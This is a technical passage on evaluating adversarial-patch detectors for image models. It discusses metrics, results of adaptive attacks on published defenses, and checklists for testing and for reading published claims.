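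Testers should also score the alarm, the location and the restored prediction separately, because a defense can be better at locating patches but worse at restoring predictions. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested two defenses, NAPGuard and PAD, against a patch called TC-EGA. NAPGuard's masks matched the true patches more closely, with an IoU of 49.23% compared with 21.38% for PAD, but average precision was higher with PAD (72.78%) than with NAPGuard (68.20%).

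A study's IoU also depends on how it averages across images. Suppose a detector finds 9,000 of the 10,000 pixels in a large patch, misses a 400-pixel patch in another image completely, and marks nothing else. Pooling the pixels gives an IoU of 9,000/10,400, or 87%. Averaging the two images' IoUs gives 45%, which better reflects the failure on the small patch.

### Attackers who know the defense

All of these tests use attacks that somebody prepared in advance, and a signal that catches those may still fail against an adaptive attack.

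In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers. Many failed even when the attacker didn't know about them, and all ten failed against attacks designed to evade them. The detectors looked for features that adversarial examples don't need to have. The methods weren't built for patches, so their failure rates don't carry over to patch detectors, but the results show why patch detectors also need testing against adaptive attacks.

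Testing a detector against adaptive attacks isn't enough if the attacks are weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Those tests were incomplete, for example because they attacked only one part of a defense or used an objective that didn't match the attack's goal.

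*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (from the computer vision conference ICCV, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on patches. Its main comparison covers nine defenses, eleven object detectors and patches that hide people. Even before adaptive attacks, the averages conceal large differences. The table gives average precision at finding people for five of the defenses. The worst case is the lowest result for any patch and detector.

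| Defense | Clean images | Patches, average | Patches, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70% | 30.74% | – |
| NutNet | 89.41% | 76.53% | 55.79% |
| PAD | 91.41% | 76.12% | 40.99% |
| LGS | 86.64% | 71.58% | 29.55% |
| SAC | 92.70% | 60.88% | 20.62% |
| Z-Mask | 90.99% | 56.71% | 6.43% |

The researchers then ran adaptive attacks and concluded that they can "substantially bypass existing defenses". SAC was easy to bypass, although its designers had reported only a small loss under their own adaptive attack. Requiring patches to be smooth was enough to get them past LGS. PAD remained largely effective, and DIFFender, which involves random noise, held up better than NutNet. Z-Mask and Jedi were also relatively robust, apparently because patches that avoid over-activation or high entropy are less effective.

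The good results are less certain than the bad ones, because an attack that fails may have been too weak. Only five of the ten defenses considered for this test had adaptive attacks in their original papers. For those five, which include DIFFender, Z-Mask and Jedi, the new study repeated the designers' own attacks. The findings of Tramèr and colleagues are a reason to try stronger ones. The researchers couldn't compute gradients through PAD's large segmentation model, so they attacked PAD indirectly, by making the patch resemble its surroundings. This may partly explain PAD's robustness. PAD also needs about 30 seconds per image.

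A convincing adaptive test of a localized-attack detector should meet these requirements:

- The attacker knows the complete system, including the thresholds and the rule for combining signals, and the attack targets all of it at once.
- An attack succeeds only if the model gives a wrong answer and the detector raises no alarm on the same image. Separate averages for errors and alarms can hide this number.
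- If part of the defense is random or blocks gradients, the test includes attacks suited to that obstacle. A failed standard attack is not enough.
- The attack gets stronger with more computation, more attempts and a larger patch. If it doesn't, the attack itself is probably faulty.
- The adaptive attack does at least as well as the ordinary one. If it does worse, the result should count the better attack for each image.
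- The attacker may choose the position and, where the threat model allows it, use several regions.
- Testers also measure how easily an attacker can trigger false alarms, if an alarm stops the system or starts an expensive check.

People who didn't design the defense should run at least part of the test, since they have more reason to keep trying other attacks when the first one fails. A certificate can replace such a test, but only for attacks within its stated limits.

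### A checklist for published claims

Before relying on a published detector, a reader can check the following points:

- **The kind of attack.** Results on backdoor triggers or on faint noise over the whole image are weak evidence about adversarial patches.
- **The false positive rate.** The paper should report it for clean images that played no part in setting the threshold, and give their number and source. A single accuracy figure can't replace it.
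- **The expected attack rate.** Put the published rates into the base-rate formula with a realistic value of π, and repeat the calculation with the worst false positive rate in the paper.
- **Harm to the protected model.** The patches should fool the model that the detector protects, and harmless patches of the same size should not.
- **New patches.** At least one test should use patches of a kind absent from training, including natural-looking ones.
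- **Size, position and number.** Look for patches that cross the token grid, patches larger than the designer assumed, and images with more than one.
- **Attention.** If the detector uses attention, look for a test in which a separate region draws it away from the harmful patch.
- **The output.** Check whether a "detection rate" counts alarms, correct locations or restored predictions.
- **Adaptive attacks.** Look for the share of attacks that cause an error without an alarm, and check who designed those attacks.
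- **Consistency.** Identical rows for different attacks, or a clean accuracy that changes with the patch, call for caution until someone reproduces the results.
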